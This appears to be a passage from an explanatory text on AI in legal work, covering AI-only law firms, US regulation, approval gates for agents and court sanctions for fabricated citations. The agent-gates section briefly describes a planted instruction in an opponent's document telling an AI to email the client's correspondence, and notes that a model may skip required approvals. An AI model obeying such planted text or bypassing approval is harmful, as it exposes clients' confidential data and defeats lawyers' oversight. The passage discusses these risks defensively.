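She also needs practice at reviewing, because a good researcher can still review carelessly. The firm can plant all five kinds of error in an old brief, let her mark it alone, and then discuss with her the ones she missed. She should not review live documents alone until she has done about as well as Mr Brandt on several of these briefs. Some of the errors should be omissions, because a lawyer who has never had to search for a case herself is unlikely to suspect that one is missing.

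## AI systems that act without a lawyer reviewing each step

Garfield.Law, an English firm that recovers small debts, launched with a polite payment reminder letter for £2. That fee covers 48 seconds of work by a solicitor who costs £150 an hour, which is too little time to check the letter against the invoice. A firm can charge so little only if software does the routine work and a lawyer reviews a small part of it. The responsible lawyer must then control the system mainly through the limits she sets in advance.

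### Garfield.Law and small debts

In May 2025, the SRA authorised Garfield, the first firm it had licensed to provide legal services purely through AI. Garfield's system helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. It uses a language model under the overall control of fixed rules. Garfield's founder, Philip Young, told the Law Gazette that approval took eight months and that the system could do everything except argue the case aloud.

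According to the SRA, the system cannot propose case law, which removes the best-known source of invented citations. This restriction does little harm, because a claim for an unpaid invoice seldom depends on precedent. The client must approve each step before the system takes it. Named solicitors are accountable for all its outputs and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance. The SRA also expected closer oversight of claims during the launch.

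The client's approval shows that he wants the step taken and agrees with the facts, but not that the step is legally sound. A plumber claiming payment for a boiler can confirm that he fitted it and that nobody paid him, but he probably can't tell whether the letter gives the debtor enough time to reply or whether the claim is too old. Someone else has to check those legal points.

At Garfield that person was Young, who is the named solicitor and holds both of the firm's compliance posts. In Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*, he said he was checking everything before it went out and would later move to risk-based sampling. He had three consultant solicitors and a barrister to call on. But Young was also the founder, so he was judging his own product. A firm that starts this way should have an outside lawyer recheck some of the work.

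*Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reports Young's account that, a year later, users approved every document and a lawyer still checked any document a language model had helped create before it went out. Garfield therefore had not yet shown that generated documents are safe to send without review.

Garfield's first trial came in May 2026. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, said a client owed her £7,000. According to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*, she used Garfield to write the letter before claim and the particulars of claim (the document that sets out the case), answer a counterclaim, and prepare four witness statements and the trial bundle. A junior barrister argued the case. The judge awarded her the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim. Solicitors Journal's *AI lawyer achieves historic court win* reports that a traditional law firm represented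 her opponent throughout, and PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court* reports that her Garfield fees were about £400.

The parties disputed whether an oral agreement existed and what its terms were, which makes for a harder case than an ignored invoice. The result shows that Garfield's papers can get through a contested trial. It is weak evidence of their quality, because a claimant with a strong case can win with mediocre papers, and the court has not published the judgment. Garfield says that users have started more than 600 claims and that it has recovered or resolved over £500,000. Those figures don't include how many claims failed, how many documents a lawyer had to correct or how many clients complained.

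### LawFairy and immigration rules

The SRA authorised LawFairy in February 2026, and the service opened in April. It tells people whether they qualify under more than 55 UK immigration and nationality routes, such as a Skilled Worker visa or citizenship. In its launch announcement, LawFairy (2026) describes itself as one of only two technology-only law firms that the SRA has authorised.

Lawyers write each immigration rule into the program as a series of conditions, and the program applies them to the user's answers. The same answers always produce the same result, and the program records the rules behind it. Generative AI helps only with the interface, according to an earlier release from LawFairy (2026). The founder, Raj Panasar, prefers not to call the system AI because people now associate the term with language models.

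The program can decide whether a salary meets a threshold, but not whether an applicant is telling the truth or whether removing someone would disproportionately interfere with family life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. LawFairy's head of commercial, Sebastian Jenks, told Thomas that the system organises the evidence on such questions and flags them for human input. Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* reports that a consumer pays £149 for an eligibility report and goes to a partner law firm for further advice. The system also advises users it identifies as vulnerable to seek advice earlier.

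Panasar's system still needs supervision because immigration rules change often. He says it needs no ongoing supervision because immigration lawyers and others tested it thousands of times, but those tests show how well it applied the rules in force at the time. Adjusting the program when the law changes, as he says he would, requires someone to notice each change, decide what it means and test the new version. This supervision happens once for each rule change instead of once for each client.

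Responsibility is also split between two companies. LawFairy Services Limited holds the SRA licence and delivers the legal services, while LawFairy Limited, which the SRA does not regulate, develops the software. In an arrangement like this, the regulated company needs a contractual right to suspend a faulty rule at once. Otherwise its solicitors could be responsible for advice they have no power to stop.

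### The firms that followed

Conclusive Legal, an SRA-regulated litigation firm, opened in November 2026, promising that a solicitor checks everything before it leaves the firm. Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026) reports a test in which the firm's system found 151 of 152 issues planted in a document. The founder, Jessica Fitzgerald, says that restricting the system to trusted sources leaves "no room" for hallucinations. The test doesn't support that claim because it counted only missed issues, not fabrications. A model can also misstate a trusted source.

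Review by a solicitor raises the price. Conclusive's letters before action start at £795, including a half-hour call, though this is a much fuller service than a £2 reminder. *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* (Wooff, 2026) defines a "full AI law firm" as one whose platform generates routine work by itself while qualified lawyers oversee the output. Conclusive and Garfield could both fit that description, so a client should ask how much of the output a lawyer reads.

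Some services avoid the SRA. Keith, a start-up that handles home sales, plans to seek a licence from the specialist conveyancing regulator, according to Artificial Lawyer's *AI-First 'Keith' Bags £2m For Property Work* (2026). The Law Gazette reports that Grapple Law, which is unregulated, offers to run claims against employers, insurers and airlines for as little as £20 a month. Legal advice is not generally a reserved activity in England and Wales, so a company can often give it without a licence. Immigration advice is an exception, which may partly explain why LawFairy wanted one. The government is also setting up an AI Growth Lab where companies can work with regulators, but taking part does not amount to authorisation, according to Solicitor News' *SRA joins government AI growth lab*.

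### Whether a human reviewer adds risk

Young told Thomas that Garfield's lawyers now rarely adjust its work, and that the human in the loop "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". He has a commercial interest in this view and gave no figures, but there are some grounds for it. A tired reviewer can change a correct date to a wrong one or hold a document until its deadline has passed. In the research on risk scores, some judges who departed from an algorithm's recommendations did worse than the algorithm.

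If lawyers rarely correct the drafts, the drafts could be good or the reviewer could have stopped reading carefully. To find out which, Garfield could collect every document its lawyers changed, hide which version came first, and ask independent lawyers which is better. Suppose they judge that 15 of 20 changes improved the document and five made it worse. If review made no difference on balance, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so this would be fairly good evidence that review helps. The reverse result would support Young. The lawyers should also grade how much each change mattered, since correcting one deadline matters more than fixing several clumsy sentences.

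Review can help at first but do harm as the system improves. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of serious errors and introduces a serious error into one document in 1,000. The table shows the results over 10,000 documents.

| Share of drafts with a serious error | Errors in the drafts | Errors the reviewer removes | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
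| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 10 | 14 |

In the first row, review halves the number of errors. In the second, it raises the number from 10 to 14. Review breaks even when

draft error rate × share the reviewer catches = rate at which the reviewer adds errors

Here that point is an error rate of about one draft in 600. Garfield would need to publish all three figures to show that it has passed this point. It could estimate the first by checking a random sample of drafts against their sources, and the second by planting errors. Even then, the answer may be to restrict what the reviewer can change, for example by requiring a second person to approve any change to a date.

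The SRA may soon be better able to ask for such figures. *SRA sets out plan for "comprehensive regulatory supervision function"* (Rose, 2026) describes a draft strategy under which most firms would mainly supply routine data and the SRA would supervise riskier ones more closely.

Sönke Lund, who chairs a working group on AI at the International Bar Association, warned in Thomas's article that a system may fail to recognise that a person's facts call for an exception or a discretion missing from the encoded rules. A low average error rate would not answer this objection. Suppose a route excludes anyone who has spent more than 450 days abroad, but officials may overlook a longer absence for a good reason. A program that contains only the 450-day limit would tell a woman who spent 500 days abroad nursing her father that she doesn't qualify. She would probably never apply, and nobody would record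 an error.

LawFairy may well have encoded exceptions like this. The danger is an exception its lawyers didn't think of, because the system can't flag a question that nobody wrote into it. A human adviser might miss it too, but she could hear about the father and wonder whether it mattered. A firm can partly make up for this by asking each user an open question about anything unusual and sending the answers to a person. It should also have a lawyer interview some of the people the system rejected, because they are the most likely to leave without complaining.

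Lund also doubts that complaints procedures are ready for a dispute in which no individual lawyer exercised judgment on the matter. A client of an authorised firm can at least complain about the firm, which has compulsory insurance and named solicitors who answer for it. Someone also exercised judgment earlier, when they wrote the rule or decided that letters of a certain kind could go out unread. A complaints handler should therefore ask for the record of that decision. If the decision was wrong, every client with the same facts received the same wrong answer, and the firm should contact all of them, not only the one who complained.

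### Utah, Arizona and unauthorised practice

American states restrict legal advice much more tightly than England does. Providing legal services without a licence is an offence or civil wrong known as unauthorised practice of law, and it usually includes applying the law to a particular person's situation. A website may explain how eviction works, but a company whose software tells a tenant what to argue in her case risks breaking the rule. Legal IT Insider notes that the US company DoNotPay faced litigation over unauthorised practice.

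Utah's regulatory sandbox, which the state's Supreme Court oversees, lets approved companies test services that would otherwise break the rules on unauthorised practice or legal ethics. One such company, Superlegal, says in its *Utah Consumer Disclosure & Regulatory Status* that it is authorised to practise law in the state although non-lawyers own it.

The sandbox has produced some of the few published figures on harm. *Utah Sandbox Evaluation*, by IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, reports that three audits found no material or substantial harm and at least satisfactory service. By January 2024 the sandbox had received 14 complaints about more than 76,000 services, and nine of the complaints involved a defined consumer harm. The evaluation gives the rate as under 0.01%, but nine in 76,000 is about 0.012%.

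This is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about software that works alone. Lawyers took part in most of the delivery models, and their share rose from 72% to 79%. The audits covered only companies with a moderate level of innovation. Complaints also undercount harm, because a client who never learns that she had a defence has no reason to complain. If only one harmed client in 100 complained, the true rate of harm would be about 1.2%. IAALS is not a neutral judge either, since Utah based the sandbox largely on a model IAALS published in 2019.

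In 2021 Arizona abolished its version of Model Rule 5.4, which in most states prevents nonlawyers from owning a share of a law firm. The new kind of firm, called an alternative business structure, can take money from a technology company, but it must have a compliance lawyer and may provide legal services only through people authorised to do so. The money could pay for an AI legal system, but the reform does not permit the system to advise anyone by itself. Utah's approach is more useful for a company that wants to remove the lawyer from routine work.

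Utah is now considering a permanent rule. According to the Utah Supreme Court's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026), its reform committee left a March presentation thinking that the court was interested in exceptions to unauthorised-practice law for AI, and open to disclaimers as part of them. Texas has had such an exception since 1999 for software that clearly states that it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice. A disclaimer warns the user that no lawyer is responsible, but it does not help her find mistakes. The Utah committee had discussed this difficulty in 2025, when it considered whether clicking through a disclaimer is a knowing waiver and how ordinary consumer claims compare with malpractice claims (Utah Supreme Court, 2025).

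The committee also struggled with wording, and its May materials (Utah Supreme Court, 2026) show that members found "software" imperfect and "technology" even vaguer. Some preferred to regulate conduct instead of types of company, because courts have power over the practice of law while legislatures regulate businesses. That approach seems better, since a rule about giving individual advice would not need rewriting whenever the products changed. In September, the committee's task list still included deciding which legal technology should count as the practice of law.

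Other states are earlier in the process. A speaker told the Utah committee in May about reform efforts in Tennessee and New York, according to the Utah Supreme Court's minutes. *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations*, a 2025 paper from the National Center for State Courts, urges state bars and supreme courts to lead such reforms before less specialised bodies do. Bars understand legal practice, but their members compete with the services the bars would regulate, so bars should not decide alone.

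### People who use a chatbot with no lawyer

Most people who ask an AI about a legal problem use a general chatbot rather than an authorised firm, and they have to check the answer themselves. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how people do this, using pseudonymous Reddit posts. They collected 10,289 candidate posts from three legal forums and three AI forums, covering January 2023 to January 2026. A language model selected the posts in which someone described using AI on their own legal matter, and two researchers reviewed its selections. This left 153 first-hand accounts, with 5,341 reactions from other users.

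Only 17.3% of the accounts mentioned any independent check. In 19.6%, the writer asked the forum to assess the AI's advice in time to act on the response. Most mentioned neither. Some of the independent checks were weak, because asking a second chatbot counted as one. People compared models in 15 accounts (9.8%), and one described making the models "argue with each other".

These figures probably understate how much people check, since someone who looked up a statute may not have thought it worth mentioning, as Owens and colleagues acknowledge. They conclude that people act on the advice because it looks like a lawyer's and is reassuring. That is plausible, but a post that doesn't mention checking doesn't show why the person trusted the answer. People who post on Reddit may also differ from those who ask a chatbot and tell nobody.

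Success stories were more common when the other side had no lawyer than when it had one. This could be because an opposing lawyer exposes weak arguments, or because people with lawyers tend to have stronger cases. Either way, someone whose chatbot helped her against a neighbour without a lawyer should be careful about relying on it against a bank, which will probably have one.

Many people who use these systems without a lawyer would otherwise get no help at all. Owens and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that low-income Americans get no help or too little with 92% of their civil legal problems. A chatbot that is right most of the time could leave them better off on average. The risk is greatest when a mistake can't be undone, such as missing the date to answer an eviction claim or signing away a right to appeal. A person who can afford only half an hour of a lawyer's time should spend it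 on those points. Someone who can't afford that can look for the deadline on the court's papers and ask a court clerk or an advice charity about anything they don't understand.

### Approval gates for agents inside ordinary firms

An ordinary firm may soon have AI agents reading clients' emails, drafting replies and sending them, even if it never planned to become an AI law firm. People tire of approving every step, so Ms Doyle should use approval gates only before steps that could do real harm. At an approval gate, the system cannot proceed until a named person consents.

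| Action | What goes wrong | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a message outside the firm | It may reveal confidential information or make an admission | The lawyer on the matter approves it. Fixed reminders with no free text can go out on a sample check |
| Filing with a court | The court and the opponent act on it | The lawyer who signs approves the final version |
| Settling | The client may lose the claim for good | The client decides after a lawyer's advice. The system may only pass on offers |
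| Paying | Money may reach a fraudster | Two people approve it, and one of them confirms the bank details by phone |
| Meeting a deadline | Nobody acts in time | An alarm goes to the lawyer, then to a deputy, then to a partner |

Deadlines need an alarm because the danger is that nobody acts in time. An approval gate can increase this risk. If the agent prepares a defence on Thursday and Ms Doyle, who must approve it, is ill, the deadline may pass on Friday while the finished document waits in a queue. The first alarm should therefore go off early enough for someone else to take over.

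The approval gate has to be a separate program that holds the passwords for the court's website, the bank and the outgoing email, because a model can fail to follow an instruction to wait for approval. Approval of a document should also lapse if anything in it changes. Under that rule, Paul Wilkins, the lawyer in the Louisiana case, would have had to approve Claude's corrected brief separately, although the gate could not have made him read it.

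The approval screen should show the recipient, the attachments, the amount and the source of each important fact, so that Mr Brandt doesn't have to look for them. If it showed only the agent's summary of its planned action, he would be relying on the system's own account to check the system.

Narrow permissions limit the harm when a gate fails. An agent that drafts letters in one matter needs to read that matter's file and save drafts, but it doesn't need access to other clients' files and shouldn't be able to delete anything. Narrow permissions also protect against planted instructions. An opponent could hide a sentence in a document telling any AI that reads it to email the client's correspondence to a certain address. A language model may treat that sentence as an instruction, but an agent can't carry it out if it isn't able to send email.

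The activity log should record what the agent received, each action it took, the versions of the model and its instructions, and who approved each document and when. The agent must not be able to edit the log. The agent's explanation of why it acted is worth keeping, but it may not match what produced the action, so Mr Pike, who investigates errors, should rely on the documents and commands. The log will also contain confidential information, so it needs the same protection as the client's file.

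Eleonora Dimitrova, a law graduate writing in Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), expects the regulator to ask for evidence from before an error, such as why the firm chose the system and what risks it had identified. She is too harsh in dismissing output checking as a sign of reactive management, since the SRA's warning notice expects solicitors to be satisfied that the cases they cite are genuine. But she is right that a firm would struggle to defend letting an agent act if it had a perfect log but no record of its reasons.

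Ms Doyle should be able to stop an agent by cancelling its access to every outside system at once. Typing "stop" into a chat window is not enough, because messages may already be waiting to go out. She then needs a list of what the agent has done and how to undo each action. The firm can correct a letter and may be able to recall a payment within hours. It can withdraw a claim, usually at some cost, but may be unable to undo a settlement. Stopping the agent also stops any reminders it was sending, so deadline alarms should run on a different system. The firm should practise these steps before an emergency.

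### One debt claim from letter to judgment

In this invented example, Mr Tindall, a joiner, fitted shelves in a café in England, and the café hasn't paid his £4,200 invoice. He uses an authorised firm whose system works much like Garfield's, and Ms Reeve is the responsible solicitor. The approvals are a cautious design, not a description of Garfield's own.

| Step | What the system does | Mr Tindall approves | Ms Reeve approves |
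|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the claim | Reads the invoice and bank records, and checks the age of the debt | The facts and the amount | Nothing, unless a rule flags the claim |
| 2. Letter before claim | Fills in a fixed template and sets the date for a reply | The letter | A random sample of letters |
| 3. Issue the claim | Drafts the claim form and particulars | The facts, by signing a statement of truth | Every claim, before it goes to the court |
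| 4. No reply from the debtor | Prepares a request for default judgment | The request and the amount still owing | Every request, after checking for a late reply |
| 5. A defence arrives | Summarises it and links each point to the evidence | His answer to each factual point | The reply and whether to continue |
| 6. An offer arrives | Passes it on the same day | Whether to accept | The advice on the offer |
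| 7. Prepare for the hearing | Assembles the bundle and lists missing documents | His own witness statement | The bundle and the statement |
| 8. Hearing and judgment | Records the result and the date for payment | Who argues the case | Any further step |

At step 1 the system finds no payment marked with the invoice number. Mr Tindall remembers that the café paid £1,000 in cash, so he changes the amount to £3,200. No lawyer could have found that payment in the file. But Mr Tindall doesn't know enough law to deal with the other problem, which is that the invoice is addressed to "Bexmoor Café". That is only a trading name, and a judgment against the wrong party could be worthless. A fixed rule requires a match in the register of companies, and when the system finds none, it sends the claim to Ms Reeve. She identifies the right company from the café's order form.

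The letter then goes out without her reading it, because the template is fixed and the rule has already caught the unusual part. She does approve the claim form, because under *Mazur* a solicitor must be in real control of the litigation. Mr Tindall signs the statement of truth, and he could face proceedings for contempt of court if he signed a false one without an honest belief in its truth. The screen should display this warning in plain words and show him the facts one at a time.

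If the café ignored the claim, the system would prepare a request for default judgment once the time for replying had passed. Ms Reeve would first check the post and the general inbox for a defence, because the system might have access only to its own messages. If the firm obtained judgment too early, the café could ask the court to cancel it.

Instead, the café replies that the shelves are crooked and offers £1,500. So far the program could follow rules about dates and amounts, but now someone has to judge how convincing the photographs are. Ms Reeve thinks he has about a 70% chance of winning the full £3,200, so the claim is worth about £2,240 (0.7 × £3,200) before the remaining costs. She advises him to refuse, and he does. He might reasonably have accepted if he had needed the money that week, so the system must not decide for him.

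For the hearing, Mr Tindall writes his own account of the job, and the system only checks it for missing dates. Garfield, which prepared four witness statements in the Taquidir case, would have to change this step if the Civil Justice Council's proposed declaration on witness statements were extended to small claims. Mr Tindall argues the case himself, and the judge awards him £3,200.

His claim took far more of Ms Reeve's time than most would. Suppose that of 100 debts, 60 end after the letter, 25 end in default judgment and 15 are defended. She spends ten minutes on each of ten sampled letters, ten minutes on each of the 40 claims she issues, five minutes on each default judgment and two hours on each defended claim. The total is 2,425 minutes, or about 24 minutes per debt, and the 15 defended claims take almost three-quarters of it.

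## Sanctions by courts and professional regulators

When a false citation passes every check and reaches a court filing, the opponent or the judge may find it. The lawyer then has to explain it, and her explanation can affect the penalty more than the citation does. This happened in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous.

Roberto Mata sued Avianca, claiming that a serving cart had injured him on a flight. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a brief, which his colleague Peter LoDuca signed because Schwartz could not practise in that federal court. Avianca's lawyers could not find several of the cases cited, so Judge Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. As Charlotin records in *AI Hallucination Cases*, they submitted purported opinions that ChatGPT had also written. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and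 ordered them to write to their client and to the judges falsely named as having written the opinions. He remarked that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the truth when Avianca first raised the problem.

### Powers and states of mind

US federal courts can punish a lawyer under several powers, which differ mainly in what the judge must find about the lawyer's state of mind. English courts have a similar range of powers.

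| Power | What the decision-maker must find | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, when the opponent asks | The lawyer made no reasonable inquiry. Good faith is no defence | A fine, the opponent's fees, or an order such as striking the brief |
| Rule 11, when the judge acts alone | Bad faith in some courts, less in others | A fine paid to the court, or a non-monetary order |
| Inherent power, which courts have without any statute | Bad faith, or conduct equivalent to it | Fines, fees, disqualification, loss of the case |
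| 28 U.S.C. § 1927, a federal statute | The lawyer multiplied the proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously". Some courts require bad faith | The lawyer personally pays the extra costs and fees |
| Professional discipline | Carelessness can breach the duty of competence. Dishonesty requires knowledge | Reprimand, suspension or disbarment |
| Wasted costs (England and Wales) | Improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct | The lawyer pays the costs her conduct caused |
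| Referral to a regulator (England and Wales) | Grounds for concern. The regulator decides the rest | Investigation, then possible discipline |
| Contempt (England and Wales) | Proof beyond reasonable doubt that she deliberately put false material before the court | A fine or up to two years in prison |

Judge Castel had raised the issue of sanctions himself, which in New York meant he had to find bad faith. Under Rule 11, an opponent who wants sanctions must send the lawyer the motion and wait 21 days before filing it, and a lawyer who withdraws the false citation in that time avoids the motion. A lawyer has no such chance when the judge starts the process, so the Second Circuit held in *In re Pennie & Edmonds* (2003) that the judge must find bad faith. The First Circuit did not require bad faith in *Young v. City of Providence* (2005), and some other courts require conduct close to contempt.

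Judges accept conscious avoidance as proof of bad faith, including when a lawyer relied on software. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, according to The National Law Review, it was enough that the lawyer knew his method was highly likely to produce fabrications. Judge Katherine Polk Failla did not have to find that he knew his citations were false. The likelihood of a fabrication rises with the number of citations. If a tool invents 1% of its citations, a brief with five has about a 5% chance of containing a fake, and a brief with 60 has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.99^60). A lawyer who knows the error rate and checks nothing might therefore be acting in bad faith when filing a long brief, even if the same conduct would be only careless with a short one.

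### Ayinde and the English courts

The High Court in London set out its powers in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* [2025] EWHC 1383 (Admin), which dealt with two cases together. In the first, a barrister at the start of her career, representing a man who wanted the council to house him, cited five nonexistent cases. Another judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each in wasted costs. In the second, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, the client did legal research with AI, and his solicitor relied on it without checking it. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist.

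Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson thought they had grounds to start contempt proceedings against the barrister. She denied using AI, so in their view she had either cited fake cases deliberately or been untruthful about how they got there. They decided not to proceed, partly because she was so junior and because they had unanswered questions about the people who supervised her, and instead referred her to the barristers' regulator. The solicitor in *Al-Haroun* had not known that the cases were false, which ruled out contempt, but the court referred him to the SRA.

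### Three severe American cases

*Flycatcher* was a trademark dispute in which the defendant's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief in June 2025 that cited 14 nonexistent cases. His response to Judge Failla's order to explain contained another false citation, and so did the reply brief he offered while that order was pending. He admitted under oath that he had relied on AI. He could instead have used proper research tools through a bar library. Failla struck his filings and, in February 2026, entered default judgment, so his client lost without a decision on the merits.

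In October she ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had uncovered the fake citations. The lawyer had asked for $43,086.59, but she cut the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman, who practised alone, had limited means. Before the cut, the fees were $42,090, which covered about 73 hours of investigating the citations and asking for payment, at the $575 hourly rate she accepted.

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Joanne Couvrette sued two of her brothers in a dispute over an Oregon winery. Briefs from her lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, cited 15 nonexistent cases and included eight fabricated quotations. After the brothers' lawyers sent him a sanctions motion, he filed amended briefs that removed the false authorities but kept the statements of law they had been cited to support. Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted cover-up, struck the briefs and dismissed the claims.

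Reports of the money differ. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) gives $109,700, which seems to come from rounded amounts. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), by a company that sells legal data, works through both court orders and reaches $110,204.38:

(15 cases × $500) + (8 quotations × $1,000) = $15,500

$15,500 + $94,704.38 of the brothers' legal fees = $110,204.38

Hoodline's *AI Legal Train Wreck Torches Oregon Winery Feud, Triggers Six-Figure Hit* (2026) and Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) report the same fee award. Of the combined sanction, costs and fees, Brigandi owes $95,998.72 and Timothy Murphy, the Oregon lawyer who sponsored him, owes $14,205.66. Vaquill reports that Brigandi had not paid the fine by June 2026 and that he told the court in July he had never used AI.

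In March 2026, the Sixth Circuit fined two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, $15,000 each in appeals that arose from a city fireworks show. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Bush (2026) found more than two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact in their briefs. One brief argued that people without lawyers are exempt from § 1927, but the case it relied on, which was real but falsely cited, had upheld sanctions under that section.

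Bush did not determine whether AI wrote the briefs, because the lawyers would not say. When the court asked how they had checked their citations, they replied that its order was void because a clerk had signed it. The court awarded the other side its reasonable legal fees and double costs under Rule 38, an appellate rule that covers frivolous appeals and requires no intent. For the fines, the court had to use its inherent power, which requires a finding of bad faith. Bush found an improper purpose partly because the lawyers had tried to force a result that the law did not allow. That reasoning could apply to anyone who cites a fake case, even innocently, so the lawyers' refusal to explain is a stronger ground for the finding.

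### Dividing the blame

Several lawyers usually handle a filing, and courts have not settled on one way to divide the blame for errors. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had breached professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. Keckley (2026) reports that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was local counsel, a lawyer licensed in the state who works with lawyers from elsewhere. He said he had received the filing at the last minute, but he accepted responsibility for its errors.

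Sparing the lawyer rewarded his candour, and he probably had the least chance of finding the errors. But receiving the brief late is a poor excuse, because he could have asked for more time or refused to put his name on it. If courts routinely excuse lawyers who see a brief late, out-of-state firms will have less reason to send drafts early.

Other judges have been harder on local counsel. In *Couvrette*, Murphy signed none of the briefs, but a local rule required him to participate meaningfully. Clarke accepted that local counsel need not ordinarily verify another lawyer's citations, but penalised Murphy for choosing to exercise no oversight at all. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, both sides cited nonexistent cases, and Legal Tech Monitor's *A Pox on Everyone's House* (2026) reports that Judge Sharion Aycock disqualified every lawyer in the case. One of the local counsel had discussed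 the drafts but never looked up the citations. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* (2026), Aycock considered her careless but not in bad faith, and sanctioned her even though she had by then rechecked all her side's filings and reported herself to the state bar.

Lawyers can be liable for a document they signed but did not read. National Law Review's *Judge Issues Public Admonition + $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations* describes a Kansas patent case in which five lawyers signed two briefs and none checked the citations. Judge Julie Robinson held that all five had broken Rule 11. She ordered the drafter, who had used ChatGPT for the first time during a difficult period in his life, to pay $5,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the court. His partners had not read the brief he wrote. Robinson sanctioned four of the five lawyers; the exception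 was apparently the associate, whom nobody had asked to check the cases.

Under Rule 11, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' breaches unless the circumstances are exceptional. Delaware's Court of Chancery has a similar rule, but in *Leiske v. Kidd* it did not sanction the firm Richards Layton & Finger. The Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) attributes this to the firm's policy. The partner who signed the brief had to pay $2,500 (Krebs, 2026, *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned*). In the Chicago lead-paint case, by contrast, the firm paid most of the sanctions. A written policy shows little about what staff do, and one of the firms in *Withers* had a policy too. Before excusing a firm, a court could reasonably ask for records of how it checked its previous ten filings.

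Perhaps the fairest test of blame is what each person could have done to prevent the error. Ms Doyle signs the brief and could always have refused to, so she would bear most of the blame for a fake case in it. Mr Brandt would share the blame if he had recorded a check he never made, and so would the firm if it had given him 20 minutes to check 60 cases.

### Whether the client should lose the case

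In *Flycatcher* and *Couvrette*, the clients lost their cases as well. American courts have long held clients responsible for their lawyers' conduct. In *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a claim after a lawyer missed a conference, reasoning that the client had freely chosen the lawyer. Sparing the client also burdens the opponent, who may have to argue the same motion again.

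But clients hire lawyers because they can't judge legal work themselves. Rule 11 partly recognises this by barring judges from fining represented clients for their lawyers' unfounded legal arguments. Oddly, Clarke could not fine Couvrette $500 over the briefs but could dismiss her case, in which she sought $12 million, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. The dismissal is easier to defend on the facts, because the brothers said that she had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself, and neither she nor Brigandi offered evidence to the contrary.

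Other courts have protected the client. The Sixth Circuit did not sanction Whiting because it had no evidence that he took part. In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals ordered the lawyers to pay $8,044.25 of the opponent's fees and let their client file a corrected brief. Sanctioning only the lawyers puts the cost on the people who caused it, and should usually be the first choice. Ending the case is justified if the client joined in the deception, or learned of it and kept the lawyer. Otherwise, a judge can remove the lawyer and give the client a month to find another.

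AI-hallucinated citations can hurt clients even when the lawyer's penalty is small. Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a lawyer who had to pay $250. The court also found him inadequate to represent the class, which delayed the class members' settlement.

### Who appears in the record

Charlotin's database listed 1,455 decisions worldwide on 17 May 2026. LexBlog had earlier reported a count of more than 1,300, almost triple the number five months before. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. It leaves out most errors that the parties corrected without a ruling. Nobody can calculate an error rate from it, because the number of filings that lawyers prepare with AI is unknown.

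*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, uses the database to examine which American lawyers get caught. It covers 114 cases from June 2023 to October 2025, leaving out 160 in which people represented themselves. The lawyers came from 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defence lawyers in 31%. The tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

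Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical offender is a small plaintiffs' practice using ChatGPT. That describes the cases well, but it doesn't show that small firms are more careless. Most American law firms are small, and seven of the 129 had more than 100 lawyers, which may be more than their share of all firms. A fair comparison would need the number of AI-assisted filings from small and large firms. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing or settle more complaints quietly. Similarly, ChatGPT may account for so many cases because it is the tool that most lawyers use.

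### Whether sanctions deter

The number of recorded cases depends on how many AI-assisted filings lawyers make, what share of them contain a fake, and how many of those someone catches. Growth in the database therefore does not prove that sanctions have failed. Suppose the number of AI-assisted filings triples in a year and opponents become twice as likely to catch a fake. Recorded cases would rise sixfold if lawyers were just as careless as before. If recorded cases only tripled, the share of filings with a fake would have halved.

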